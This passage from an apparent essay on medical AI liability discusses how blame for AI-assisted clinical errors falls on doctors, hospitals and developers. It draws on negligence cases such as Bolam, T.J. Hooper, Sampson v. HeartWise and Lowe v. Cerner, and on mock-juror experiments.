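One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the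 right thing to do, the warning started again.

News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical one mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish accepts that the pilots had the time and information to save the plane, but she objects to how much blame they received compared with the people who had designed the controls and left the old sensors in place.

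Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and because investigators had traced the fault before the accidents became widely known.

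The specialists in the operation example are easier to blame than those technicians, because they suspected that the advice was wrong. If they follow it and the patient dies, their notes will show that they had wanted to operate. If they reject it and she dies in surgery, the file will contain a warning from a system with half their error rate. Recording both opinions separately helps a hospital learn, but after any bad outcome, one of the two records will seem to prove that the specialists should have known better.

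Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about law. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from AI as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Official guidance in England requires a health professional to make the final decision. Developers also have a commercial reason to describe a system as support for clinicians, because that gets it to market faster and more cheaply. Suing the clinician and her employer is usually easier than proving a defect in the software.

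Their closest example comes from cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything. They describe no doctor who has taken the blame for an AI's mistake, so their paper is a warning about what could happen. The Medical Protection Society has since used the same term, according to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*, but it has an obvious interest in the question because it represents British doctors accused of wrongdoing.

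Lawton and colleagues suggest that AI should give doctors and patients information to discuss instead of a verdict to accept or reject. In the operation example, the system could estimate the patient's chances with and without surgery, which would help her weigh the two and leave the specialists with a more familiar kind of decision. But if the specialists can't check the estimates, they face the same problem. Smith and colleagues point out that opaque probabilities from a supposedly superior system would steer a clinician much as a recommendation does.

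### Superhuman judgement

Christopher Myers, Shefali Patil and a surgeon at Johns Hopkins argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that hospitals are asking too much of doctors by expecting them to use AI to avoid mistakes and also to know when to ignore it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers as calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". The article cites research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable for harm involving AI than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

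Other surveys show a similar but less lopsided pattern. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents attributed a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis to the clinician, 49.5% to the developer and 28.3% to the institution, with many blaming more than one party. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises research in which the public mostly blamed physicians, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. These surveys measure whom people blame, who may not be the party that is morally responsible.

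The experiments on trust support calling it "superhuman" to always know when to follow an AI's advice. When only the skin doctor or only CORA was right, the doctor's final answer was wrong more than a third of the time. If every such mistake deserved blame, ordinary competent doctors would regularly deserve it.

Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports that Myers compared the demand on doctors to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it. He and his colleagues therefore want hospitals to do more, by giving doctors checklists, tracking patients' outcomes and letting doctors practise with AI on simulated cases. But the comparison exaggerates what a surgeon needs to know. She is more like a pilot whose airline hasn't told her how often the altimeter fails. She doesn't have to understand the neural network, but she does have to know how often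 it is wrong about patients like hers.

### Control or only a signature

Many people want a doctor to approve whatever an AI recommends. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say AI must keep a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board (2026). In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of responsibility that "there has to be a physician behind it". The physicians in that study agreed they were responsible but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work.

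A doctor's approval of an AI's recommendation may change very little. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys an AI with a better record than its physicians. The clinic tells the physicians to review the system's output instead of assessing patients fully, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. Most of them would probably accept whatever the system recommends. European law requires human oversight of high-risk medical AI but gives little detail on how to carry it out, and Giorgetti and colleagues warn that oversight could become a way to ensure there is someone to blame.

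If a physician at this clinic approves everything, she catches none of the system's mistakes. If she rejects recommendations at random, she will introduce more mistakes than she corrects, like the specialists who overrode the system at random in the earlier calculation. She can stop any recommendation but can't tell which ones to stop. This gives her too little control to be blameworthy for the mistakes she lets through, though she might deserve some blame for signing as if she had checked.

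*Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, a statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, rejects the assumption that physicians will notice when AI fails or agree to supervise it. It argues that physicians should be able to rely on AI as pilots rely on GPS when they plan a flight. That is a reasonable goal for developers, but a system that is wrong about one patient in ten has not met it.

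According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and his co-authors argue in the *JAMA* essay described earlier that human oversight could make care worse once AI is consistently better than doctors. If they are right about some task, keeping a doctor there only to sign would harm patients just to have someone to blame. Removing the doctor would still leave someone responsible, because the hospital would have to answer for its decision to let the system act alone.

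The specialists in the operation example have some control. They can examine the patient, confirm that the system had the right data, find out how well it has done with similar patients and ask for another opinion. They should be held responsible for doing those things properly, but not for missing an error that none of those checks would have revealed.

A hospital can find out whether its doctors have this kind of control. If a system is right 90% of the time, a doctor who has approved all 5,000 recommendations it gave her has approved about 500 mistakes. The hospital should then ask whether she had enough time and information to judge the recommendations, and what happened to the last doctor who rejected one.

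### What the patient's agreement changes

The specialists can explain the disagreement to the patient and let her choose. If she follows the system's advice and goes without surgery, her decision matters morally because she has accepted the risk. If the specialists had cancelled the operation without telling her why, they would have wronged her even if she had recovered.

She can also decide how to weigh the possible mistakes, which records of past cases cannot settle for any patient. By the earlier calculation, following the system makes sense only if she thinks missing a needed operation would be less than 2.25 times as bad as having a needless one. A patient who dreads surgery might consider missing a needed operation twice as bad, and another might consider it ten times as bad.

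The patient's agreement does not make the advice more likely to be right, and it does not release anyone from duties they already had. She accepted the risk that a carefully tested system might be wrong about her, but not the risk that nobody had checked whose scan it was. If she dies because of a fault that the developers knew about and hid, they are as much to blame as if she had never agreed. Agreeing to a risk also does not mean that she gave up her family's claim to compensation.

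The agreement also counts for less if she lacked information that could have changed her mind, such as how the system's record compares with the specialists' for patients like her. If there is no such record, the specialists should say so. People can agree to an unknown risk, as volunteers in drug trials do, provided they know it is unknown. She can't check the advice any more than the specialists can, and their wording will influence her. She might choose differently if they say "the computer disagrees with us" than if they say "a system that makes half as many mistakes as we do disagrees with us", even though both are true.

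Smith and colleagues note that a patient's right to choose between treatments does not clearly include a right to choose the tools her doctor uses to recommend one, though they think patients should ideally be able to refuse AI. When the doctor and the system agree, many patients may not mind whether AI was used. But if the specialists are thinking of cancelling an operation because of the system's advice, the patient needs to know that to make an informed choice.

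The patient's agreement also has more force when the advice is against surgery. A competent adult can refuse an operation for any reason, including that a machine advised against it. If she refuses after the specialists have told her everything they know, they may not operate, and they deserve little or no blame if she dies. If the system had recommended surgery and the specialists had opposed it, her agreement would only have permitted them to operate. A surgeon would still have had to decide whether to do so, and the patient's consent would not have justified an operation that the surgeon believed would do more harm than good.

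## How negligence law judges the doctor who follows or rejects the advice

Suppose the husband of the patient who died without surgery sues the specialists for negligence. To win, he must show that two things are more likely true than not: that the specialists fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her death. The standard of care is the conduct that courts expect of a reasonably competent professional in the same situation. Everyone now knows that the specialists chose wrongly, but that alone doesn't prove they fell below this standard.

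Courts have set few precedents on how an AI's advice affects the standard of care, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). Lawyers therefore reason mostly from older cases in which doctors disagreed with one another.

### Custom as the measure of care

The test that Berz applies to AI comes from two English cases. In *Bolam*, decided in 1957, a hospital had given a man electroconvulsive therapy without using relaxant drugs or holding him down, and the convulsions injured him severely. Some doctors of the time took those precautions and others did not. The hospital won, because a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if that body is a minority.

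*Bolitho*, decided in 1997, limits *Bolam*, which on its own would let a profession excuse any habit that enough of its members shared. A child had died after doctors did not put a breathing tube into his airway, and experts disagreed about whether they should have. The House of Lords found for the defence but held that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, which requires the experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits. In *Marriott*, a later case, the court found it indefensible not to refer a man with a head injury to hospital, because even a small chance of a bleed in the brain was too serious to leave unchecked.

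If the specialists in the operation example had operated, *Bolam* would have protected them, since other surgeons would have done the same. A claimant's lawyer could still use *Bolitho* to argue that it is illogical to ignore a system with half the surgeons' error rate. The surgeons' defence would depend on the stakes. In the life-or-death version of the example, operating is sensible even when the system is probably right. If the operation would only have spared the patient a few weeks of pain, surgeons who had never looked at the system's record would find it harder to defend their usual practice.

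The specialists cancelled the operation, however, so they need a responsible body of surgeons who would have cancelled it too. The outside surgeon's agreement with the system is some evidence that such a body exists. But few surgeons today would testify that they withhold a standard operation because a machine advises against it and nobody can explain why.

American courts reach a similar position. A patient must usually show that the doctor departed from what an average, competent doctor in the same field would have done. Each side calls medical experts to testify about that standard, and a jury decides whom to believe. Some states have moved towards asking what a reasonable physician would do, which gives customary practice less weight. Many states protect a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession, much as *Bolam* does.

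### Why departing from custom is risky

In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in *JAMA* what this reliance on custom means for a doctor with an AI. In their example, the AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy, which may be the standard dose or an unusual one. The advice may be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor may follow it or reject it. That gives eight possible cases:

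| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No harm | Harm, and she is probably liable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Harm, but she is probably not liable | No harm |
| Non-standard care, and right | No harm | Harm, but she is probably not liable |
| Non-standard care, but wrong | Harm, and she is probably liable | No harm |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, those in which she departed from standard care and the patient was harmed, regardless of what the AI advised. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion of Price and his colleagues that the legally safest way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". A doctor who uses it that way gets little from it, because an AI that is better than standard care is most useful when it disagrees with standard care.

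In the operation example, following the system leads to fewer mistakes but carries all of the legal risk. Suppose surgery is the standard treatment, and the system advises against it for 26 patients on whom the specialists disagree. The system is right about 18 of them. If the specialists always operate, they perform 18 needless operations and are liable for none. If they always follow the system, they wrongly withhold 8 operations and may be liable for all 8.

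Rules of proof also favour operating. If a patient dies during surgery that the system advised against, her family has to prove that she didn't need it. Their only evidence may be that the system is right in 69% of such disagreements. That seems to meet the standard of "more likely than not", but Berz describes a long reluctance among judges to decide one person's case using statistics about a group. A family whose relative died because she didn't have an operation can usually point to the disease that killed her.

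A doctor who follows correct advice can still face a legal claim. Suppose a patient rightly goes without surgery and then dies of an unrelated infection. Her family will learn that the surgeons had wanted to operate but changed their minds because of a computer's recommendation. The surgeons may win, but only after a two-year legal dispute.

Price and his colleagues expected the table to change. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* reports that they predicted doctors would first be able to defend unusual treatment by pointing to an AI's advice, which would make the bottom-left case safe. Courts would hold doctors liable for rejecting good but non-standard advice only much later, if at all.

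### The argument for a duty to follow

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that courts will fairly quickly come to find doctors negligent for not using AI that outperforms them. They start from the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tug that sailed along the Atlantic coast into a storm in 1928 without a working radio, which could have picked up the weather warnings. Tug owners had no general custom of carrying radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that this was no defence. Radios were cheap, the danger was great, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

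American courts have since applied this reasoning to many industries, though they have been slower to apply it to medicine. Froomkin and colleagues expect this to change. They predict that once an AI is more accurate than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, by a statistically significant margin, a hospital that doesn't use it will need a good excuse if a patient is harmed. Insurers and hospitals will then insist on its use. Courts should expect both a doctor and an AI until the AI alone does as well as the two together, at which point the AI will be enough.

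They also conclude that a doctor takes "a terrible malpractice risk" by overruling a machine that is much more likely to be right.

They define an AI as superior only if it makes fewer errors of one kind, such as missed diseases, without making more of the other kind, such as false alarms. A system that doubled the number of missed cancers while cutting false alarms would not qualify, even if its overall score were better.

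The tugboat case supports a duty to consult the system more strongly than a duty to obey it. Hand faulted the owners because their tugs could not receive the forecast. If a captain had heard it and sailed anyway, the court would have had to consider his reasons, such as a sick crewman or a rising barometer. The specialists in the operation example have already received the system's advice, so *T.J. Hooper* leaves open whether they may reject it.

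A duty to obey the system would also lead to the wrong decision in the life-or-death version of the example. The system can satisfy Froomkin and colleagues' definition by making half as many needless operations as the specialists and missing half as many necessary ones. Yet, by the earlier calculation, always following the system in disagreements would lead to about 16 deaths for every one that resulted from always operating. A court assessing negligence has to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how often each side makes one. Hand's later formula does this by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Even an operation that kills 2 patients in 100 can be a small burden compared with that harm.

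Their argument is much more persuasive when a wrong answer either way does similar harm, as when a needless operation is about as bad as a delayed one. Suppose also that the surgeons had no information that the system lacked, and that the system's record holds for patients like this one. If the surgeons insist on their own view, they will be wrong in 18 of 26 disagreements, and a court would have good reason to ask what they were relying on.

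Froomkin and colleagues object to the future they predict, in which the threat of lawsuits makes every doctor follow the AI. Hospital records would then contain only the results of AI decisions, so nobody would see how patients would have done under a different choice. The AI could keep making the same mistake because it would be trained on records of its own decisions. In the operation example, surgeons would stop operating against the system's advice, so the hospital would stop finding the diseased organs that show that the system was wrong. Froomkin and colleagues propose that courts define the standard of care to include meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor.

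### What Berz adds to accuracy

Berz replies that better statistics alone should never create a duty. A clinician can only be expected to act on what she can reasonably grasp, and an average says little about whether the system is better than this doctor with this patient. She would expect a doctor to follow an AI's recommendation only if four conditions hold:

1. Regulators have approved the system, and it suits the patient and the decision.
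2. A body with authority over medical practice has endorsed it. In England, that could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS.
3. Before anyone used it, the developers disclosed what it is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly.
4. The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave this particular recommendation.

If they do hold, the doctor still has no duty to follow the advice, but she has to explain why she departed from it, just as she would with a NICE guideline. Berz would accept the explanation that the patient falls outside the group the system was designed for, or that the system's training data were biased in a relevant way, but not that the doctor felt uneasy. This is close to the rule suggested earlier for overrides.

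By this test, the specialists in the operation example were free to operate. Nobody could tell them why the system advised against surgery, so the fourth condition is not met, however good the system's record is.

In a different version of the example, NICE has endorsed the system for this decision, the developers have published its results for patients like this one, and the screen shows that the advice rests on a stable scan and falling markers of infection. The surgeons operate anyway and the patient dies. They have an explanation that a court should accept if her abdomen had become rigid after the system ran, but they may have none if she had merely looked unwell to them.

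Berz's second and third conditions would remove the real danger that a surgeon could lose a lawsuit for doubting a system whose record came from a brochure, or one that nobody had tested on patients with kidney failure. Her doubt that any AI can be shown to be better than a particular doctor is less convincing, because a hospital that has run a long silent trial has figures for its own surgeons and patients that a court could use.

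The fourth condition is harder to defend. A psychiatrist who withheld lithium from a patient who clearly needed it could not excuse herself by saying that nobody is sure how it works. As Berz points out, most AI systems have not been through the kind of trials that drugs have passed, but that is a reason to demand better trials. Once a system has passed them, it is less clear why a court should disregard its advice unless someone can explain it.

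The tools Berz recommends for explaining advice may not help much either. They include methods that rank the facts about a patient by their effect on the result, and heat maps, which did little to protect clinicians from biased advice in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A hospital could satisfy her condition by adding a heat map to the screen, and its doctors would lose a defence without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

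Following advice can be negligent too. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI has failed to detect a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, the doctor starts with a strong defence. She loses it if she used the tool on a kind of patient it was never tested on, or ignored symptoms that suggested a tumour. When a mistake would be grave and nobody can see the reason for the advice, she may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination or a blood test supports the advice, she can rely on the advice even if nobody can explain how the system reached it.

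This part of Berz's argument matters most to the husband. The specialists checked the patient's data and consulted an outside surgeon. If they had cancelled a life-saving operation based only on the system's recommendation, the husband's case would be much stronger.

He might have a separate claim about what they told her. English doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Berz argues that such risks can include a known weakness of the AI in patients like her. Berz thinks the duty may not arise if nobody has tested the system on such patients, which gives hospitals a troubling incentive not to run those tests.

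### When the records are missing

The husband's lawyers will want to know what the system recommended, which version of it was running and which scan it used. The hospital may no longer have any of this information. Missing evidence usually hurts the person who has to prove the case, so a hospital could benefit from keeping poor records.

When evidence is missing, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means it assumes the evidence would have hurt the party that should have produced it. Judges have done this since at least 1722, when *Armory v Delamirie* was decided. A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith, who kept its stones. Because the goldsmith would not produce them, the court valued them as if they had been of the finest quality.

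Two modern cases show when a court will draw an inference from missing evidence. In *Keefe*, an employer had breached its legal duty to measure noise levels on its ships. The court therefore judged the worker's evidence about the noise generously and the company's sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the claimant wanted an inference from a missing log of phone calls. The judge refused because nobody had a duty to keep the log.

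Berz derives two questions from these cases. The first is whether the evidence is missing because someone breached a duty to create or keep it. The second is whether that duty was meant to protect people like the claimant from this kind of harm. If a hospital deletes the system's output the same night, the answer to both may well be yes. The husband would still have to prove his case, but a judge could more easily accept his account of what went wrong.

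The European Union's AI Act would strengthen such a claim in member states, because it requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That is short compared with the three years a patient generally has to sue in England. A hospital that deletes its logs after seven months could comply with the Act and have no logs to show a court if a patient sued later.

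Berz would go further and let opacity itself count against the hospital. She writes that a party that uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". The cases only partly support her. The goldsmith had the stones and Keefe's employer could have measured the noise, but a hospital can't produce an explanation that never existed, and *Shawe-Lincoln* suggests that a court won't penalize it for failing to. A court could fairly penalize it for losing the inputs, the output, the version number and the surgeons' notes on why they accepted or rejected the advice.

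The husband could also try the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a court infer negligence from an accident that doesn't normally happen if people take care, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Berz doubts that it will often apply to AI. Even a carefully tested system is sometimes wrong, so one wrong recommendation is only weak evidence that someone was negligent.

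### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, a jury may make the final decision, and jurors may not think about AI as lawyers do. Researchers have tested this by presenting members of the public with fictional lawsuits.

In *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the best-known experiment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or signs of lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned one group to hear nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI had also missed the problem or had found it.

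When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, although she had made the same mistake on the same scan in each version. Bernstein warned that missing something an AI has flagged could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

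Participants were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong, and they had good reason to be. If half of a system's flags are false alarms, a competent radiologist must reject many of them, but jurors see only the patient she was wrong about because the others never sue. Without the error rate, jurors may assume that anyone who ignores an AI is careless. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), Bernstein said he suspects that people overestimate how accurate AI is.

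A follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 varied only when the radiologist read the scan. The patient had a suspected stroke, and the scan was meant to rule out bleeding before doctors gave a drug that dissolves clots. The AI flagged a bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the drug made the bleeding worse. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice.

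The second figure is close to the share who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. Reading the scan twice therefore removed roughly all of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same injury. The participants seem to have judged her conduct as well as the outcome, as negligence law requires. Nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also reduce the blame on a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

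Both radiology experiments concern a missed disease, which a radiologist cannot defend as customary practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) directly tested the scheme of Price and his colleagues. About 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the woman came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

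| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

People gave credit both for following custom and for following the AI. If they had cared only about custom, the first and third rows would have the highest scores, because the patient gets the standard dose in both. But a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was generally rated no better than one who accepted it. German adults rated her slightly higher, though chance could explain the gap, and the American participants of 2020 rated her a little lower.

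This matters for the specialists because the system gave them non-standard advice. Judging by these ratings, operating would give them little legal protection, and cancelling would be less legally risky than the eight-case table suggests. The German doctors' ratings are relevant because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, and these participants stand in for those experts.

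The penalty for rejecting an AI that agreed with custom was much smaller in the later American sample, where the gap between the first and last rows fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held, but the size of the gap would also matter to a doctor. The two samples may have differed in ways other than the date.

These people read a short text. They did not sit through a trial, hear rival experts or debate the verdict with eleven other jurors. Most real claims settle before a jury hears them, though lawyers consider a jury's likely verdict when they settle. In England, judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury, so the results are little help in predicting how *Bolam* will work there.

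### How the fear of a lawsuit changes treatment

Bernstein expects more defensive medicine, which is treatment that doctors choose to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than to help the patient. He expects radiologists to order extra scans and tests to avoid contradicting an AI. His colleague Grayson Baird explained why in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

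Suppose 1,000 patients with suspected strokes have scans, and 20 of them have a brain bleed. An AI flags 18 of the 20, along with 50 patients who have no bleed. A radiologist who uses her own judgement rejects 45 of the 50 false alarms but also one of the real bleeds. If she is afraid of being sued, she might accept every flag instead, which catches one more bleed but wrongly diagnoses 45 more patients with one.

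For some of those 45, the mistake means only another scan. Others may miss the clot-dissolving drug, which works only in the first hours after a stroke, and be left with a disability it could have prevented. Accepting every flag might still be right if an undetected bleed is bad enough, but the radiologist is weighing her own legal risk instead. Her one missed bleed is an obvious lawsuit, with the AI's flag in the file, while a patient who did badly without the drug may never find out that a false alarm was the reason.

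Reading each scan twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after, is a better form of self-protection because the radiologist forms her own view before the AI can influence it. But it takes more time. AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44% in the Swedish breast-screening trial, and a hospital that required two readings of every scan would lose much of that saving. If the hospital requires the second reading without giving radiologists fewer scans, they may only glance at each scan the first time.

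Surgeons in the operation example may get conflicting legal advice. A lawyer who knows the eight-case table will tell them to operate, because custom protects them. One who has read the jury experiments may tell them that the system's warning will look terrible in court if they operate. Neither lawyer has considered how likely the patient is to need the operation or what would happen to her without it. The second lawyer's advice will probably become the more common as juries and expert witnesses grow used to AI, and it is the more dangerous when surgery would save the patient's life.

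A badly drafted reform could add to that pressure. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. The association's complaint is fair, particularly where a hospital requires its doctors to use the product. But if using a product "as intended" comes to mean following its advice, the law would protect a surgeon who followed bad advice but not one who overrode the advice for a good reason and turned out to be wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting any doctor who checked what she could and recorded a sound reason at the time, whether or not she followed the advice.

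## How liability is divided among developers, hospitals and doctors

If a new law shielded the surgeons, the husband could still sue the hospital that bought the system and the company that built it. He could also sue all of them together, because a court can hold several parties liable for the same death. But he has to prove different things against each:

| Whom he sues | What he must prove | Why he may lose |
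|---|---|---|
| The surgeons | They fell below the standard of care, and she would probably have lived if they hadn't | Other responsible surgeons would have done the same |
| The hospital | It employed surgeons who were negligent, or was itself careless in choosing, testing or maintaining the system, and this caused her death | More careful testing would not have exposed the error |
| The developer, over the product | A fault in the design or the warnings caused her death | Nobody can say what the fault was |
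| The developer, over its advertising | It made a false claim about the system, and someone relied on it | Nobody can show who relied on the claim |

Past cases give limited guidance. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. Few concerned AI, and the courts did not seem to distinguish it from ordinary software. *Sampson* and *Lowe*, described below, involved simpler programs than the system in the operation example.

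### Suing the hospital

An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. This helps the husband only if the surgeons were negligent. Even then, it may not help in the United States, where many surgeons are independent contractors.

A patient can also argue that the hospital itself was careless. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, one of the cases that Mello and Guha describe, the alleged mistake was failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. With AI, the mistake is more likely to be using a system that nobody has tested on the hospital's own patients.

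Suppose, as before, that the hospital skipped the silent trial. If the wife had kidney failure, the trial would probably have led a sensible hospital to stop using the system for patients like her, so the husband can argue that skipping it caused her death. If her kidneys were healthy, the trial would have confirmed that the system works well for patients like her. She would have received the same advice, so his claim would fail even though the hospital was just as careless.

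### A contract that leaves the decision to the doctor

Software makers often write into their contracts that the doctor makes the final decision. The Alabama Supreme Court considered the effect of such a clause in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, who was 29, had his heart checked. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. A local clinic gave Sampson a set of tests licensed from a company called HeartWise. The clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise, where software labelled each one normal or abnormal and no doctor looked at them. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner at the clinic told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

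His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In 2023, the court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise. The contract said the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise's job was to enter the measurements correctly, run them through accurate software and send back a report. Alicia had accused it of misreading her husband's scans and missing his illness, but reading scans and making diagnoses were the clinic's job.

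Alicia's own experts did not blame the software either. A cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a man of 29 through it. Alicia had also conceded that Alabama's separate law for claims about medical care did not cover HeartWise.

The contract gave HeartWise only limited protection, although Bettelheim attributes the company's escape from liability to it. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its software. Alicia lost partly because she had neither alleged nor proved that the software was inaccurate, and a family with evidence of inaccuracy would have had a stronger claim.

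HeartWise's brochure said that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease, although the ultrasound covered only part of the heart. The court revived Alicia's fraud claim against the company because a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. One judge disagreed, noting that when a form asked how Sampson had heard of the clinic, he wrote "Sister" and left the internet box blank.

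The negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors also survived, but for a procedural reason. The lower court had dismissed it although the doctors had not requested a dismissal. The ruling therefore leaves open whether they should have questioned the report.

The husband may also have a promising fraud claim. If the developer advertised 90% accuracy and hid the system's poor results in patients with kidney failure, he could prove that from the developer's records without knowing how the system works. But his wife probably never saw the advertising, so he would have to persuade a court that the hospital's reliance on it is enough.

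HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. This comparison fits the operation example badly, as did the earlier one with MRI scanners, because the system gives the surgeons a conclusion rather than an image to interpret. A court would have good reason to find that the developer of such a system had taken on part of the decision, whatever the contract said.

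### A defect that experts can point to

A software maker did worse in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under Virginia law. In April 2016, Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gallbladder removed. He had sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing, so his surgeon ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen, entering the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 pm.

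When she chose "once" from a menu, the software moved the start to 10 o'clock the next morning, a default the hospital had set. But the order screen still showed 4:34, and the hospital could not change that. The real start time appeared only at the end of a list of 30 orders, which the surgeon could approve without scrolling through them. At about 10:30 the next morning, she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage that an oxygen alarm would have prevented.

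His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court voted two to one to send it to a jury. Lowe's experts had shown that the screens broke published design standards for medical records software. A doctor at another hospital had complained in 2009 that the software delayed a patient's medicine until the next day, so a jury could find that Cerner should have warned its users.

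Cerner argued that other people had caused the injury, including nurses who had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs. The Fourth Circuit replied that an injury can have several legal causes and that Lowe had to show only that the software was one of them. This part of the ruling would help the husband most, because a developer can nearly always point to a doctor who could have caught the mistake.

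The dissenting judge, J. Harvie Wilkinson, thought Lowe had sued Cerner because it could afford to pay. He blamed the surgeon and the nurses, noting that staff had used the software for six years without such an accident. He also warned that fear of such lawsuits could keep products that make patients safer off the market.

Lowe's experts could point to a misleading screen, but nobody can identify which part of an opaque system failed when it gives wrong advice. Mello and Guha found that claimants struggle in such cases because they have to show how and why the software went wrong, not just that it did. Most American states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available.

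Some courts have doubted whether software is a product. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha mention, the court dismissed design-defect claims because it did not consider algorithms to be products. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most American decisions lean against treating intangible things, such as computerised information, as products, but takes *Lowe* as a sign that the question is far from settled.

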